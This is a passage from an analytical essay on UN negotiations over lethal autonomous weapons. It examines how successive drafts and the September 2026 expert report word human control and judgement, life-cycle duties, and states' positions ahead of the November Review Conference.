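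Pakistan criticised the same sentence from the other side. Its delegate thought that "provided they determine" would let a state satisfy the whole paragraph by making a determination in good faith, regardless of its ability to constrain the weapon afterwards. The determination would then replace control, when it was meant to be the reason for control. Bangladesh and Nigeria worried that "indirectly" could reduce human involvement to a formality.

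Norway agreed that a determination before activation is sometimes enough, but not always, because the duty of constant care in Article 57 may require people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Building on an Irish proposal, it suggested that people must judge whether the weapon's use complies with IHL in the circumstances of that use, and must remain able to act on their judgement. In its text, Norway also acknowledged that people may exercise control at different stages of the life-cycle and that constant direct control is unnecessary.

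Singapore feared that Norway's wording would still amount to constant control. Norway answered that it meant only that when the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that time. The wording would not require people to reassess an attack in the seconds after an interceptor is launched if the law does not require it.

Norway's version shows that a text can mention the life-cycle without encouraging states to neglect control over attacks. It lets states begin control as early as they like, but still requires a human judgement about the circumstances in which the weapon is used.

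### One test for the drafts

Suppose a state tests the heat-seeking aircraft thoroughly and its lawyers approve it. The army then launches it with the target profile the engineers installed and lets it choose every target. No officer considers what the aircraft is likely to strike on this flight or who may be nearby. Would the state have complied?

The December 2025 rolling text of the GGE on LAWS uses verbs of different strength for different duties:

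| Subject | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|
| Using a weapon whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires | "prohibited" |
| Complying with IHL in use | "may only be used" |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | "is needed" |
| Human assessment of legal obligations; limits on targets, area, time and number of engagements | "should" |
| Legal review, testing, training, control across the life-cycle | "should" |
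| Taking the text's rules and measures into account in design, development and use | "must" |
| Individual accountability, including through a human chain of command | "must" |

On a fair reading, the state does not comply with the text, because human judgement is needed to ensure that the weapon's use and effects are lawful, and nobody exercised judgement about this use. But the state would have some room to argue, because "is needed" does not specify who has to do what. The provision calling for a human to assess the legal obligations is more specific, but it is only a recommendation. The prohibition depends on whether the weapon's effects *can* be anticipated, so on a quiet and well-studied road the state might claim that they could have been anticipated, even though no officer tried to do so.

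The duties this text sets for the early stages of a weapon's life-cycle are no stronger. The draft states that its recommendations add to existing legal obligations, so members of Additional Protocol I would still have to review new weapons. Stop Killer Robots still argued that in a binding instrument every provision meant to prevent harm should be a legal requirement. Under the draft, a state could have done too little testing and human assessment without breaching a mandatory rule on either, unless the result was an unlawful attack.

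The July 2026 draft gives much the same result, judging by the ICRC's description. The ICRC treats human judgement and control as a separate requirement from the life-cycle duties, so a state that tested its aircraft well would have met those duties and still failed the control requirement. According to Norway, the draft was also clear that it did not require constant direct control. It had dropped the earlier limit to military objectives by nature. That limit would have ruled out target profiles for buses, no matter how the army used them.

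Under the chair's September sentence, the state fails more clearly, because nobody made a determination based on the anticipated effects of an attack. The state's best defence would be to call a whole campaign one attack and point to a determination made in the capital. Norway's version rules out most of that defence by referring to the circumstances of use. Under Israel's version, the state could pass if the attacks turned out to be lawful and good design counted as human judgement.

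Judging by the United Nations transcript, Russia's position at the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference was that states should choose their own forms and methods of control. This makes a requirement for human control almost impossible to violate, because a state could choose testing the weapon as its method and then declare itself compliant.

### What the final report kept and dropped

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. The text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement among 128 states, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). UNODA now lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The discussion below relies on descriptions of the report by the chair, Human Rights Watch and Türkiye, not on the exact wording of its paragraphs on control, so any conclusion about the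 test is provisional.

The chair told the preparatory meeting that the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. It also contains measures to reduce risk at various stages of the life-cycle, and requires that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. Human Rights Watch also reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgement.

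If so, the state with the unattended aircraft probably fails, since it can show good engineering but no human judgement about the aircraft's use. We can't be sure without the report's exact wording on how control is exercised. The state clearly fails if the adopted text kept the chair's reference to a human determination about the attack, but it could argue that it passes if the text moved towards Israel's version.

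The order of the words changed too. Drafts had referred to human judgement and control, but by September the phrase was "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed this because the old phrase suggested continuous human control over a weapon in operation. Pakistan disliked it because, if only the judgement is described as human, a reader might conclude that a machine can supply the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to attach "human" to both nouns. Britain supported the change because some of the controls that keep an attack lawful, such as a timer that switches off a weapon, are not human mechanisms. But somebody has to set the timer, and Pakistan's delegate observed that somebody also has to set areas, target profiles and deactivation.

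Several duties that apply early in a weapon's life-cycle were removed from the text in the final week. According to another automatic transcript from the same United Nations series, the chair explained on 3 September that he had removed a paragraph under which states were not to manufacture or acquire weapons that could not be used lawfully. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.

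Delegates had also spent part of the week debating the qualities that engineers should build into a weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, Australia asked to put "adequately" before terms such as "predictable", Britain wanted simulations only when necessary, and Ukraine wanted the measures against biased data and automation bias to say "must" instead of "should". Human Rights Watch reports that by the end, the text no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability or ethical considerations. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

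Some governments also cut the paragraphs on early control, which complicates the neglect argument. If they mainly wanted to use early control as a reason to avoid commitments on control in use, they would have had reason to keep those paragraphs. A government that wants freedom of action may prefer fewer commitments at every stage. The ICRC had warned only weeks earlier that losing the early commitments would make control in use less meaningful.

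A clarification the chair made shortly before the adoption points the other way. According to the United Nations transcript, he recorded that the group understood its definition of autonomous weapons to distinguish between two cases. In the first, the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves identified a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. In the second, the weapon is given a category of targets and works out which objects to attack, and such a weapon still meets the definition. By this understanding, the engineer who writes a profile for armoured vehicles has described a class of targets, but no one has yet selected a target. A state that called her profile a human choice of targets would contradict the understanding on which the group proceeded.

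### National statements and the November mandate

Türkiye joined the consensus but first put its own interpretation on record. Its delegate said that wherever the text used "must", it reflected duties a state already had and bound each state only as far as its own obligations went. She listed several such paragraphs, including the one on legal reviews. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so it would review weapons according to its own obligations and did not accept that this wording reflects settled customary law. She added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

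If her list matches the adopted text, legal reviews moved from "should" in December to "must" in September. She said the list was not exhaustive, so the paragraph containing the measures of control, which it did not mention, may also have used "must". If it did not, the agreed text would require the review but leave the commander's measures optional, and a state could cite its review without having to take those measures.

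Austria's delegate told the preparatory meeting that people must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. She said the outcome fell well short of Austria's expectations, that important paragraphs had been deleted, and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria still considered the text a sound basis for negotiating a protocol and thought another round of discussion without that aim would settle nothing. Russia hoped for further discussion but saw no convincing case for new restrictions on these weapons, which it thought could help armed forces comply with IHL.

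Each side got part of what it wanted at the Review Conference in November. Anews reports that states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, and that the group of experts will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that a binding instrument remained possible, although the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and cited a General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that most states supported binding rules while the United States and Russia opposed them.

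Until that is settled, even a "must" in the experts' report creates no new legal duty. The wording can still affect other documents that refer to what the law requires. Varella quotes what is reportedly a term of OpenAI's 2026 contract with the US Department of War, under which the company's system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no law requires human control, as the American delegation maintains, such a term gives no more protection than the department's own policy.

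### Neglect, or an opportunity for it

None of this shows that any state has used life-cycle wording to avoid judging targets. Showing that would require a case in which a government was asked who had assessed a particular attack and pointed to its reviews and tests because nobody had assessed it. None of the campaigners, diplomats or reporters cited here describes such a case.

Days before the Review Conference, an Amnesty International official said in a joint statement with Human Rights Watch (2026) and Stop Killer Robots that reports of armed forces testing, integrating and deploying autonomous weapons were increasing. That makes the issue more urgent, but a commander may still use such a weapon carefully. Varella also cites the use of AI for targeting in Gaza and Iran. Those examples mainly involve tools that recommend targets to people, so if reviewers there approved strikes too quickly,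 the failure was in human control during use, and life-cycle wording did not cause it.

Israel's drafting proposals show that at least one government wanted a text that did not require a human determination for each use. They are evidence of what the state wants to be allowed to do, but little evidence of how its commanders behave, because a government may want legal freedom that its officers rarely use.

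The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none exist. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in individual attacks. Armed forces have good reasons to keep such details secret, and a government that had neglected to judge a target would have a further reason for secrecy. The December draft would have required states to investigate and report possible violations of the law, but through internal mechanisms, so outsiders might still not learn whether anyone had judged the target.
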